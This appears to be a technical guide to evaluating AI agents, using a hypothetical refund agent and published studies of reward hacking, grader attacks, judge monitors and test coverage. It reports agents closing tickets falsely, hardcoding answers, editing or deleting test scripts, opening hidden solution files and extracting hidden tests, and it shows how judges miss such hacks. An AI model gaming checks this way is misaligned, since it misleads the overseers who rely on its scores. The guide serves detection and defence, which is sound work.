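If reviewers check 5% of cases and recognize every fault they see, they will catch a recurring fault on its 20th occurrence, on average. If the fault is that the agent enters refunds in cents where dollars are expected, and so overpays by about $4,949 per toaster, the shop would lose about $99,000 before the team finds out. A simple rule that compares each refund with the amount paid can run on every transaction and would stop the first overpayment. Teams should use such rules wherever an error is expensive and easy to define, and keep human review for problems like a misstated policy.

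Waiting for complaints can do more harm. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses eight customers a day, one in ten complains, and a complaint takes five days to reach the developers. The first complaint arrives after ten refusals on average, and another 40 customers are refused before anyone can act. Customers are also more likely to report errors that hurt them, and someone mistakenly given $4,999 for a toaster has little reason to complain. For an insurance agent in the study by Pan and colleagues, feedback came only through delayed consequences such as financial losses or late approvals for patients.

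A team can test a new version on copies of live requests, using a simulated payment tool, while the old version continues to serve customers. This lets the team find new kinds of request and some changes in the data without paying anyone by mistake. The test can't show how a customer would have answered the new version's questions, so the team usually tries the new version next with a small group of real customers, and a person approves each refund.

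Each failure found in live use should become a task in the benchmark set, with the original tool results and memory saved where privacy rules allow. Over time, the set will contain many requests that the agent once got wrong. It will be good at detecting the return of old faults, but its average score will no longer estimate how well the agent does with ordinary customers. To estimate that, the team needs a second set drawn at random from recent traffic and replaced regularly.

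## Testing for reward hacking

Most of the refund agent's failures lower its score or leave it unchanged. Marking tickets as resolved without helping the customer raises it. If h is the share of tickets that the agent really resolves and x the share that it only marks as resolved, the reported score is

M = h + x

Suppose one version of the agent resolves 80% of tickets and falsely marks another 2% as resolved, while a second version resolves 70% and falsely marks another 25%. The first scores 82% and the second 95%, so a team that picks the version with the higher score gets the one that helps fewer customers.

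### Reward hacks and what resembles them

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from honest errors and from heuristics, which are shortcuts that work for many test cases without solving the general problem. It also treats ambiguous tasks, whose tests reject some correct answers, as a separate category. All of these can occur in the refund agent, and each can leave a ticket marked "resolved".

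| Behaviour | Example in the refund agent | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hack | It can't find the order, does nothing for the customer and closes the ticket | The grader, and whatever trained or tuned the agent to do this |
| Honest error | It misreads the order number, refunds the wrong kettle and closes the ticket | The agent's handling of orders |
| Overfitted heuristic | It tells everyone with a late parcel to wait a day and closes the ticket, which was right for most test tickets | The agent's method, and the range of test tickets |
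| Ambiguous task | It hands the case to staff and closes the ticket, because nobody specified whether a handover counts | The instructions or the grader |

An evaluator can usually tell these cases apart by reading the trace, but not by checking the end state. The trace shows whether the agent looked for the order, what it found, and what it did just before it set the status.

### Two questions that need different tests

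A team can test whether its grader is exploitable or whether its agent actually exploits it. To test the grader, someone tries hard to pass without doing the task. One success proves the grader has a weakness, but even many failures don't rule one out, because a better attacker might succeed. To test the agent, the team gives it ordinary instructions and counts hacks over many runs.

An agent may rarely hack tasks even when they are easy to hack. Gabor and colleagues made every one of their problems easy to hack, yet OpenAI's Codex hacked only one of the 145 unambiguous ones. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected runs in which agents had explicit instructions to pass command-line tasks by a shortcut. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 2,146 times, but in 1,027 of these runs it solved the task properly. The other 1,119 runs show which graders are weak, but not how often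 the model would hack without being told to.

A weak grader is worth fixing even if the current agent doesn't exploit it, because the next model might, and tuning an agent on the grader's score rewards any version that exploits the weakness.

### What EvilGenie measured

EvilGenie contains 154 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. For each one, the agent works in a folder with the problem description, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs them, and it can read and change all four. Gabor and colleagues held out 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, which the agent never sees. Nine of the 154 problems are ambiguous.

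They ran three commercial coding agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Result | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *145 unambiguous problems* | | | |
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Heuristic | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Reward hack | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Deleted the testing script | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
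| *9 ambiguous problems* | | | |
| Reward hack | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

Hacking was far more common on the ambiguous problems, some of which an agent can hardly pass without hacking. A team that finds many hacks on one task should therefore check the task before blaming the agent. Gabor and colleagues also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in the same harness. The hacking rate fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but the problems stayed the same, so the newer ones may instead hack on harder tasks.

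### Held-out tests

An agent that copies the expected answers from the visible tests should fail held-out tests, which it has never seen. On the unambiguous problems, nine submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Two of these were reward hacks, three were heuristics, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual input. A failed held-out test is a reason to read the solution, but doesn't prove that it is a hack.

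The held-out tests also missed three of Claude Code's heuristics, which passed every one because the test cases for those problems covered the possible inputs poorly and the held-out cases came from the same pool. Most of Claude Code's hacks failed even the visible tests because it had hardcoded only a few of the answers, so a team that examines only passing runs would not see these attempts.

Holding out 30% of the refund agent's tickets would not reveal reward hacking if the status field graded them too, because the agent can close an unseen ticket as easily as a familiar one. The team needs a different check that it keeps out of the tuning score, such as comparing each resolved ticket with the payment ledger or counting the customers who write again about the same problem within a week.

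### Detecting edits to the tests

A program can compare the test files before and after a run. This takes almost no compute and detects tampering that isn't visible in the solution. Gemini CLI once removed the time limit from the testing script. Gabor and colleagues counted this as a hack, although the submitted solution was correct and passed the held-out tests.

Detecting edits to test files can produce false alarms too. Gemini CLI several times deleted the testing script after its correct solution had passed, probably because it had learned in training to clean up its own test files. The deletions were unwanted but gave the agent no advantage. The method also misses hardcoded answers, which don't change the test files.

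The grader scores the refund agent on the ticket's status, which the agent sets through `reply`, one of its normal tools. This is similar to letting an agent edit the test files it is graded on, except that the refund agent doesn't have to tamper with anything. Evaluators can log status changes and flag every "resolved" that follows no refund, answer or handover.

### Model judges and human readers

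Gabor and colleagues gave several language models each problem and its submitted solution, and asked whether the solution was a hack, a heuristic or an honest attempt. On unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hack. They conclude that model judges are highly effective at this task and that held-out tests add little.

The evidence for this is thin because the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code contained only 12 hacks, about four of them on unambiguous problems, judging by the published percentages. Even with no misses in four cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for the miss rate extends to 60%. People read every submission that any method flagged but only some of the rest, so a hack that no method flagged and no one read would count as honest work. On ambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two hacks. Both misses involved a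 problem with an incorrect test case. GPT-5 had not seen the test cases, so a solution written to match the incorrect one could look like a genuine mistake.

Contest solutions are also short. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six mostly small and cheap models as judges on 5,021 cases from six existing datasets. The best exceeded 93% accuracy. But the four strongest models with results on every dataset did worse on runs with many steps and tool calls than on the other cases. Their accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower, and the share of hacks they caught was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. The two groups of cases also differ in length, subject and type of hack, so tool use may not be the cause. Still, a team that monitors an agent should expect results closer to those on the runs with many steps and tool calls.

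A judge's ability to detect reward hacking can depend on what the agent writes about its own actions. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate the hacks in their collection and set the threshold so that the model flagged 5% of honest runs.

| What the judge read | Hacks caught |
|---|---|
| The agent's full commentary and its actions | 82% |
| Commentary rewritten to remove mentions of hacking, and the actions | 62% |
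| The actions and their results only | 44% |

The 82% detection rate is too favourable for ordinary use. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) explains that the agents' reasoning in those runs still refers to their instructions to hack, which agents in normal use would not have. If 20 of 1,000 runs were hacks, a judge with a 62% detection rate would catch about 12 of them and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980.

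A model judge also reads text that the agent has written, which gives the agent a way to influence it. Gabor and colleagues note that model judges are more vulnerable to prompt injection than held-out tests. For the phone benchmark GAIA2, Froger and colleagues use a grader that limits the judge's role. It compares every action that changes something with a reference action. Rules check identifiers exactly, and a model judges only free text, such as the wording of an email, with added checks against hacking. On 450 runs labelled by people, this grader agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a model judge alone. The judge alone had a precision of 0.53. If that refers to the runs it accepted, as is usual for a grader, almost half of those runs were failures, and an agent tuned against such a judge could learn from many undeserved passes.

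Borderline cases, which are often disputes about the task, still need human review. For example, if an agent fixes a test that wrongly rejects a correct answer, some reviewers would call this tampering and others would call it helpful. The team should write down its rule for such cases before labelling starts.

### Planted shortcuts

A tester can plant a shortcut and record whether the agent takes it, instead of searching traces for unknown hacks. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this with text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. The agent plays the game and can also use a simulated file system, which contains a hidden file with the solution, source code with an exploitable bug or, in two-player games, the opponent's instructions. Every action passes through a program that records a hack when the agent opens the forbidden file or exploits the bug, so no judge is needed.

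In the full benchmark, each model played series of three games. The table gives the share of series with at least one hack for four of the twelve models.

| Model | Opened the hidden solution | Exploited the bug | Read the opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% |

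An agent that ignores one planted shortcut may take another, so passing a test with only one shortcut is weak evidence that the agent is honest. For most models and games, hacking became more frequent as the games became harder. When models kept their memory over ten games of Wordle, they often needed several games to discover the hidden file, and after the first hack they almost always hacked again. A test with one short, easy task would miss much of this behavior. Explicitly forbidding hacks made them less frequent but did not eliminate them.

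Automatic recording can miscount hacks. Roth and colleagues count any reading of the hidden file as a hack, even if the agent opened it by chance and did not use it. The method also misses hacks that the test designers did not plan for. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which applies the method to 89 command-line tasks, acknowledges this limit.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, put the shortcut into data. Their agents had to build models that predict a value y from 50 numbers x. In one of the three tasks, many records come from the same source e, such as one user or device, and

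y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise

An agent can learn the first term honestly. The offset bₑ does not depend on x, but the same sources appear in the training data and the public test data, so an agent can look the offset up. This improves the public score but fails on a hidden test set with new sources. The second task contains near-copies of test records in the training data. The third task has nothing to learn, so the honest result is 50% accuracy.

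Two model judges read the runs of seven agents and classed an average of 57.1% as reward hacking, from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the two tasks with a numerical target, the median increase in root-mean-square error from the public to the hidden set was 1.005 for runs classed as hacking and 0.012 for the others. This difference supports the verdicts but doesn't independently confirm them, because the judges had seen the error figures.

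Agents still need to be tested for reward hacking even when their instructions warn against it. Half of the runs included an explicit warning against leaked and duplicated data, so hacking in those runs can't be explained by agents being told only to improve the public score. The hacking rate was 54.0% with the warning and 60.2% without it. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the improvement, with a drop of 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked 8.3 points more often when warned.

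Kimi K2.5's hacking rate is low partly because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the other 79, the rate was 46.8%. An agent that does little work has few chances to cheat, so a team should report the hacking rate alongside the share of tasks that the agent seriously attempted.

For the refund agent, a planted test could be a valid refund request made while the payment service is down. The agent should escalate the request and leave the ticket open. A rule can record every run in which the agent marks the ticket "resolved" instead, and a reviewer can then briefly check the trace to distinguish hacks from cases in which the agent misread the error message. The tickets should vary in difficulty and include some that would take the agent far fewer steps if it closed them early.

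### Attacking the grader

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited five benchmarks of command-line work. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each task description, told them to pass without solving the task, and withheld the grader's code. A model judge then removed the runs that had solved the task. Of 4,848 passing runs, 3,632 were hacks, and 323 of the 1,968 tasks (16%) could be passed without being solved. People checked the first 49 of these 323 tasks and found no false positives. In many of the hacks, the agent submitted something with no working logic, invented the expected output or replaced a program the tests relied on.

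*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) reported 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860. The earlier total of 1,968 describes the same collection but counts 108 tasks twice because they belong to two of the benchmarks, according to Bercovich and colleagues' breakdown. With 1,860 as the denominator for both reports, the exploitable share still rises from 17.4% to 22.0%, so the difference in totals explains only a small part of the rise.

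The rest comes from the number of tasks classed as exploitable. Both audits list 238 in SETA, the largest of the benchmarks, but the count in the other four rose from 85 to 171, including a rise from 13 to 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The description of the October audit gives no reason for the increase. It lists the same three attacking models, 4,848 passing runs and 3,632 hacks, so a change in how the researchers counted tasks is more likely than better attacks. Until someone explains the difference, "about a fifth" is as precise as these audits allow. Both counts are minimums, because other attackers may exploit tasks that these models did not.

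### Repairing the grader without rejecting honest work

Zhong and colleagues also automated the repair of graders. One model attacks the grader, a second changes the grader to block any attack that succeeds, and a solver then attempts the task honestly. The change stays only if the honest solution still passes. The cycle repeats until the attacker fails or the budget runs out. The attacker can read the grader's code, which helps a weaker model find faults that a stronger one might otherwise find later.

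The repairs were tested on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors and the grader checks the output and measures the speed. The selected tasks share one grader, so the repaired grader was evaluated on a single task. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 133 attacks based on 15 publicly reported strategies. Before the repairs 62% succeeded, and afterwards none did. Without hints, the success rate of Gemini's attacks fell from 76% to 0%, and that of Claude Opus 4.7's attacks fell from 61% to 0%.

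An attack counted as successful only if the grader reported at least a twelvefold speedup, so the count of zero successful attacks doesn't rule out smaller undeserved gains. Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and reused them against each version of the grader. They argue that reusing the attacks makes no difference, since the attackers saw neither the grader nor its scores. But an agent in development often sees its score and can keep trying.

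At first, the repaired grader also rejected every honest solution, because the repairs had blocked a common way of submitting programs. The solver hadn't exposed this problem because it was one fixed reference solution, chosen to save time, that didn't submit programs that way. After one further repair, the grader accepted 98% of honest attempts by Gemini and 92% by Claude, and still no attacks succeeded. The gains were smaller on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where graders differ from task to task. The success rate fell from 50% to 39% for known attacks and from 39% to 17% for unhinted ones, but it also fell from 76% to 65% for honest attempts.

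Zeng and colleagues improved the procedure by moving the grader into a separate environment that receives only the files the task asks for, then running the repair cycle with stricter checks on honest solutions. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| State of the grader | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks with known strategies | Attacks with the grader's code |
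|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separate environment and repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation alone stopped most of the known attacks and cost no honest successes. But an attacker who could read the grader still succeeded in most attempts after up to 15 rounds of repair. On KernelBench the figure was 81.1%. A team should therefore keep the grader's code away from the agent and treat a repaired grader as harder to exploit, and not as safe. When Zeng and colleagues left out the checks on repairs, only 71.2% of honest attempts passed, which would have made capable agents look worse than they are. (Tests that reject correct solutions are also what discredited SWE-bench Verified.)

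For the refund agent, separation means that another program decides whether a ticket is resolved. That program reads the ledger and the customer's later messages, and the agent has no tool that can change either record.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

Once a team has found reward hacks, it has to decide how to score them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness, for example by extracting information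 about hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Every row uses the same runs. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, which may underestimate its ability. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for the estimate. Counting them as successes measures how well the model gets past the grader. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also notes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different result with clearer instructions.

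The refund agent's success rate depends on how false closures are counted. Suppose the agent resolves 70 of 100 tickets, fails openly on 10 and falsely closes 20. Its success rate is 70% if false closures count as failures, 87.5% if they are excluded (70 of 80), and 90% if they count as successes. The 70% figure matches what customers experience. A report should state which rule it uses, how many hacks were found and which method found them, because undetected hacks count as successes under all three rules.

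### An order of checks by cost

1. List everything the grader reads and mark what the agent can write. This takes no runs at all, and for the refund agent it immediately exposes the status field.
2. Run scripts that do no work. One returns empty replies and another sets every ticket to "resolved". If either passes a task, the grader needs repair before anyone tests an agent with it.
3. Protect the grader's files and records, or move the grader into a separate environment, and log every attempted change.
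4. Add a held-out check that measures the purpose of the task in a different way, such as the ledger or repeated complaints. Review the runs in which it disagrees with the score.
5. Plant several kinds of shortcut in tasks of different difficulty, and give the agent its ordinary instructions. Repeat this whenever the model or the instructions change.
6. Have a model judge read full traces, including failed runs, and measure how many known hacks it catches when the agent's commentary is missing.
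7. Let a model attack the grader, repair what it finds, and rerun a varied set of honest solutions after each repair. Zeng and colleagues estimate $1.45 to $4.42 per task for the models' work, without some of the judging and review.
8. Have people read the flagged runs, the successful attacks and a random sample of runs that nothing flagged. This is the slowest check per run.

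## Measuring how much of the agent the tests have exercised

Coverage is the share of some list that the tests have exercised, so anything missing from the list can't lower the figure. If each of the refund agent's seven tools has run in at least one test, its tool coverage is 100%, even if no test contains a request about several items. Interpreting a coverage figure therefore starts with knowing what was on the list.

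| List | What full coverage can still miss in the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Lines of code in the harness | The dropped second call, because a message with one call can execute the same lines |
| Tools that each agent may use | Cents passed to a tool that expects dollars |
| Sequences of tools | The false note about headphones, which can return in a perfectly ordinary sequence |
| Kinds of request | A kind that customers have only just started to send |
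| Known failure modes | A mode that nobody has seen yet |
| Models the agent should support | Any fault that a few runs per model don't reach |

A program can count the lines of code and read the tools and models from the agent's configuration. A team has to identify kinds of request and failure modes from traces and complaints, and nobody knows the total number of either. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* notes that there is no widely accepted standard for how much coverage is enough in agent testing, which makes projects hard to compare. Because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, a team can also report how many of these items it has exercised at least 29 times, which is usually enough to reveal a fault that occurs in one run out of ten.

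### Agents, tools and handoffs

In a system of several agents, the configuration usually states which tools each agent may use and which agents can hand over to which others. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, turn this into a graph. Its nodes are agents and tools. Its links are of three types: an agent may use a tool, an agent must not use a tool, or one agent can hand over to another. The tests then have to produce evidence for four lists of items:

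- every agent that a request can reach
- every allowed link between an agent and a tool
- every restricted link between an agent and a tool
- every handoff from one agent to another

For a set of tests X and one of these lists O, coverage is

Cov(X, O) = (items in O for which at least one test in X produced the evidence) / (all items in O)

Their main example is an airline customer service system with three agents. A triage agent receives each request and has no tools. One specialist answers questions with a lookup tool, and another changes seats with a seat tool. The triage agent can hand a request to either specialist, and both can hand it back. The system has 13 items in total: three agents, two allowed links, four restricted links (the triage agent with both tools, and each specialist with the other's tool) and four handoffs.

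Two ordinary conversations could cover nine of the 13 items and leave all four restrictions untested. A request for a different seat can exercise the triage agent, the seat specialist, the seat tool, and the handoffs in both directions. A question about baggage can do the same for the other specialist.

The team could also reach full coverage by deleting the four restrictions from the specification. Kahani and Bagherzadeh create no test item for a pair that is neither allowed nor restricted, and they count an empty list as fully covered. The score would be nine out of nine, even though the system would be less safe. A coverage report should therefore give the length of each list, and someone should investigate any list that has become shorter.

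### When a restriction counts as tested

Most runs contain no forbidden call because the agent has no reason to make one. When a customer asks about baggage, for example, the triage agent doesn't need the seat tool, so the run doesn't show whether the restriction on using it holds. Kahani and Bagherzadeh count a restriction as tested only when there is explicit evidence, such as an attempted call, a refusal or a rejection by the harness. To get this evidence, a test has to give the agent a reason to make the forbidden call, such as a direct request to the triage agent to change a seat.

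In the experiment, simulated versions of the forbidden tools recorded every attempted call and returned a refusal. Each attempt counted as a violation by the agent. If the agent made no attempt, it had resisted those particular messages, but the run couldn't show whether the harness would have blocked a call. Checking that requires a unit test that gives the harness a prewritten message containing the forbidden call.

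### Results for ten workflows

Kahani and Bagherzadeh extracted graphs from ten public workflows built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for writing agents. The graphs contained 49 agents, 47 tools and 403 items to test. For each tool link and handoff, a language model wrote a customer message meant to produce the evidence. It had up to five attempts and could revise the message after each failure.

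| Items | Number | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed tool links | 65 | 45 used (69%) |
| Handoffs | 41 | 31 made (76%) |
| Restricted tool links | 248 | 23 violated (9%) |

The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 tool links and 36 of 48 handoffs, but only the table's figures total 403 when added to the 49 agents.

The tests missed items for different reasons. In four small workflows, they reached every tool that was at most one handoff away from the first agent. They often missed tools that were two handoffs away, and tools belonging to an agent whose role was similar to another agent's. Of the 20 missed tool links, 11 were in one investment workflow, and many of these were objects that the test harness could not call as ordinary tools. Better messages would never cover such objects, so a team should either repair the harness or remove the objects from the list and record why.

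A covered item can also hide a fault. In one workflow, an assistant was supposed to transfer the user to a Spanish-speaking assistant if the user preferred Spanish. In the first three attempts it answered the user itself, twice in Spanish. It made the transfer only when the fourth message asked to be connected to someone who could help in Spanish, and the handoff then counted as covered. The first three attempts are arguably more informative, because most customers would not know to ask for a handoff.

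Restrictions make up 62% of the 403 items because each tool that an agent may not use adds one. The largest workflow, with 12 agents and 12 tools, has 132 restrictions. A single percentage for all the items would depend mostly on restrictions, so it is better to report the four lists separately. The violation rate comes from one run of each evaluation with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, which both wrote the messages and ran the agents. The rate is a poor guide to other models, but each of the 23 violations comes with a message that a developer can use as a test.

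Tests can cover every item on these lists and still exercise few combinations. The refund agent has seven allowed tools and no handoffs to other agents, so its graph has only eight items if nobody declares a restriction. Seven short conversations, each calling a different tool, would cover all eight items but never run two tools together, so they could not reveal the mismatch between cents and dollars.

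### Tool sequences and a combined score

The obvious next list is the sequences of tools that the agent can follow, but their number is usually unknown. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a system for finding out whether a new version of an agent has become worse, estimates it with a formula from ecology called Chao1:

estimated total = d + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here d is the number of different sequences observed, f₁ the number seen exactly once, and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Suppose the refund agent's tests produced 30 different sequences, of which 12 appeared once and 6 appeared twice. The estimated total is 30 + 144/12 = 42, and coverage is 30/42, or 71%. If one more run produces a new sequence, the estimated total rises to about 45 and coverage falls to 69%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that coverage can fall temporarily like this, so a small drop after adding a test doesn't mean that the tests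 have become worse.

The estimate applies only to sequences that the same kinds of input would eventually produce. If every test request is about one item, neither the count nor the estimate includes the sequences that arise from requests about several items.

Sequence coverage is one of five shares in AgentAssay:

- the tools called, out of all available tools
- the sequences observed, out of the estimated total
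- the states reached, scored as 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of different simplified states and λ is a constant set from earlier runs
- the extreme parameter values tried, such as the smallest and largest refund
- the models tested, out of those the agent should support

The overall score is their geometric mean:

C = (C₁ · C₂ · C₃ · C₄ · C₅)^(1/5)

Bhardwaj chose the geometric mean over the ordinary average because it penalises imbalance. Perfect tool coverage could partly make up for having no tests of extreme values in an ordinary average, but with the geometric mean the whole score is zero if any share is zero.

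Suppose the refund agent's tests cover all tools, 71% of sequences, 63% of states, half of the extreme values and one of two models. The overall score is 65%. Testing either the second model or the remaining extreme values would raise it to 74%, so someone who sees only that score can't tell which of them is still untested. Halving λ would raise the score from 65% to 69% without any new tests.

A combined score can still warn of problems if the team keeps the lists and λ fixed and investigates any large fall. But there is little evidence that a higher score means better tests. Bhardwaj expects tests with higher coverage to find more faults and cites an experiment as confirmation, but the experiment reports tokens, costs and response times, not the number of faults found. The five shares also leave out kinds of request, so a test set with only single-item tasks can score high.

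The refund agent's team would learn more from the separate lists and their gaps, as in this invented report:

| List | Exercised | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 7 of 7 | None |
| Pairs of tools that pass on a value | 7 of 8 | `lookup_order` to `issue_refund` |
| Kinds of request in last month's traffic | 11 of 12 | Several items in one request |
| Models | 1 of 2 | The backup model |

The second and third rows each lead directly to a test that can reveal one of the agent's known failures.

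### Looking for gaps in a safety benchmark

A team that uses an existing safety benchmark doesn't have a list of all the unsafe things its agent could do. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tried to measure what such benchmarks leave out. Their method, SafeAudit, works as follows:

1. For each test case in the benchmark, a language model writes a rule that would prevent the unsafe action, in the form "must" or "must not".
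2. A program selects a small set of rules that covers as many cases as possible, and a person removes duplicates. With these rules in its instructions, the agent no longer fails the benchmark's cases.
3. A language model describes 25 ways in which a chain of tool calls could go wrong, such as a search that returns several matches from which the agent silently picks one. It then writes 20 realistic cases for each, or 500 in total.
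4. The agent attempts the new cases while the rules are added to its instructions one at a time. After each addition, a model judge reads the runs, and cases that it now considers safe drop out.
5. The cases still unsafe after the last rule, divided by 500, give the uncovered rate.

For example, a benchmark case about a skipped check might produce the rule that the refund agent must check eligibility before every refund. In a new case, a customer who has bought two similar kettles tells the agent to refund "the kettle" without asking any questions. The agent checks the eligibility of the wrong kettle and refunds it. This case counts as uncovered because the agent followed the rule and still made an unsafe payment.

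In one of the real cases, the agent replied to the invoice in the right email thread but took the payment link from a second thread, which contained a forwarded and possibly malicious message.

Chen and colleagues report that existing benchmarks fail to cover more than 20% of unsafe behaviour. Their main experiment used three agents in 12 simulated environments, and the share the benchmarks missed was above 20% in 19 of the 36 results. It was below 20% in all 12 results for AgentHarm, one of the three benchmarks.

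The uncovered rate also depends on how a model generated the cases in the denominator. For the same benchmark and the same agent (GPT-4o-mini in the email environment), the rate was 56.4% with SafeAudit's cases and 31.8% with 500 cases that a model wrote directly from a description of the agent. Nobody can count all unsafe situations, so neither figure is the share of them that the benchmark omits. The figures also don't measure the share of live requests that would go wrong.

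The uncovered rate also depends on the agent. The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, which were already old in 2026. In the health environment, the rate was 69.6% with GPT-4o-mini and 13.4% with GPT-5. The rate was lower because GPT-5 behaved more safely in situations that the rules didn't mention, not because the benchmark had become more complete. Not all newer models did as well. Qwen3-32B had rates between 27.8% and 46.4% in five environments.

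The judge adds further uncertainty. Its safety verdicts are wrong in 8.5% of cases, and GPT-5's rates in the five environments were only between 6.6% and 13.4%, so the judge's errors could account for much of those rates. With a second judge, based on GPT-4.1, the email result for GPT-4o-mini fell from 56.4% to 45.8%, but the result for a banking environment rose from 37.8% to 43.6%.

An uncovered case doesn't always reveal a gap in the benchmark, because the agent may have ignored a rule that applied. A model compared the remaining cases with the benchmark and, in most environments, classified more than half as new patterns, but many were not new. The method can also miss real gaps, because a case drops out as soon as the judge considers one run safe. If an agent acts unsafely in 80% of runs whatever the rules, and there are ten rules, the case has only about an 11% chance of surviving all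 ten rounds.

SafeAudit is therefore more useful as a source of new tests than as a measure of completeness. A reviewer can read the surviving cases, discard those the judge got wrong, and add the rest to the benchmark.

### Estimating how many failures will be of a new kind

For failure modes, a team can estimate what is missing from the failures it already has. Suppose it has collected 60 failures and sorted them by mode, and nine of the modes appeared only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next failure belongs to a new mode is

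U = f₁ / n = 9 / 60 = 15%

where f₁ is the number of modes seen exactly once and n the number of failures. To see why this works, imagine setting aside each of the 60 failures in turn and comparing it with the other 59. Exactly nine of them would look new. If the next failure arises in the same way as the earlier ones, it should be new about as often.

The estimate is rough because there are so few failures. If the 15% is treated as a simple proportion, its 95% interval is about 7% to 27%. The estimate also doesn't give the number of unseen modes, but Chao1 can estimate that. If five modes appeared exactly twice, the number unseen would be about 9² / (2 × 5), or eight.

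The probability per run may be more useful. If the 60 failures came from 1,000 runs, the probability that the next run fails in a new way is about 9/1,000, or 0.9%. The agent would also fail at roughly this rate if the team repaired every known mode without breaking anything else. It would then be much more reliable, but the 15% would no longer apply because all the remaining failures would be of new kinds.

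*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this approach to fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of inputs to find bugs and security holes. The idea comes from ecologists who catch insects in a rainforest and use the rare species in their sample to estimate how many species they have missed. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect, and a species can be a path through the code, a crash or another behaviour. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs with a fuzzer called AFL, for a total of 8.2 months of running time. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew, even though AFL bases new inputs on earlier discoveries and so does not draw them independently at random.

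Even when no test has failed, the method gives an upper bound on the probability that the next input exposes an error, according to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018). Suppose 1,000 runs of the refund agent produced no failures, and 20 tool sequences appeared once each. The probability that the next run produces a new sequence is about 2%, so a failure that always involves a new sequence is at most that likely. The bound doesn't apply to a failure in a familiar sequence, such as a refund of $4,599.

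This method is harder to apply to agents than to conventional programs. A fuzzer can run millions of inputs while software identifies the path each one takes, but a team testing an agent may have only a few dozen failures, which people have to sort. One reviewer may count wrongly refused headphones and wrongly refused earphones as two modes, and another as one. If the second reviewer merged six of the nine single failures into larger groups, the estimate would fall from 15% to 5%. The team should define its failure modes before counting, for example by grouping failures that the same repair would prevent. It should also start a new count when the model changes or customers' requests shift.

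### Generating tasks to find new modes

Waiting for unknown failure modes to appear in live use can be expensive, so *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks to look for them. A language model starts from a benchmark task that the agent fails and builds variants with a different setting or extra practical demands. When the agent fails a variant, a model describes the mistake and the condition that triggered it, then builds sibling tasks that keep the condition but change the subject, data or file format. For example, if an agent analysed a CSV file but never saved the report, a sibling might ask for a database query whose result also has to be saved. Running the same agent on several siblings shows whether it repeats the mistake.

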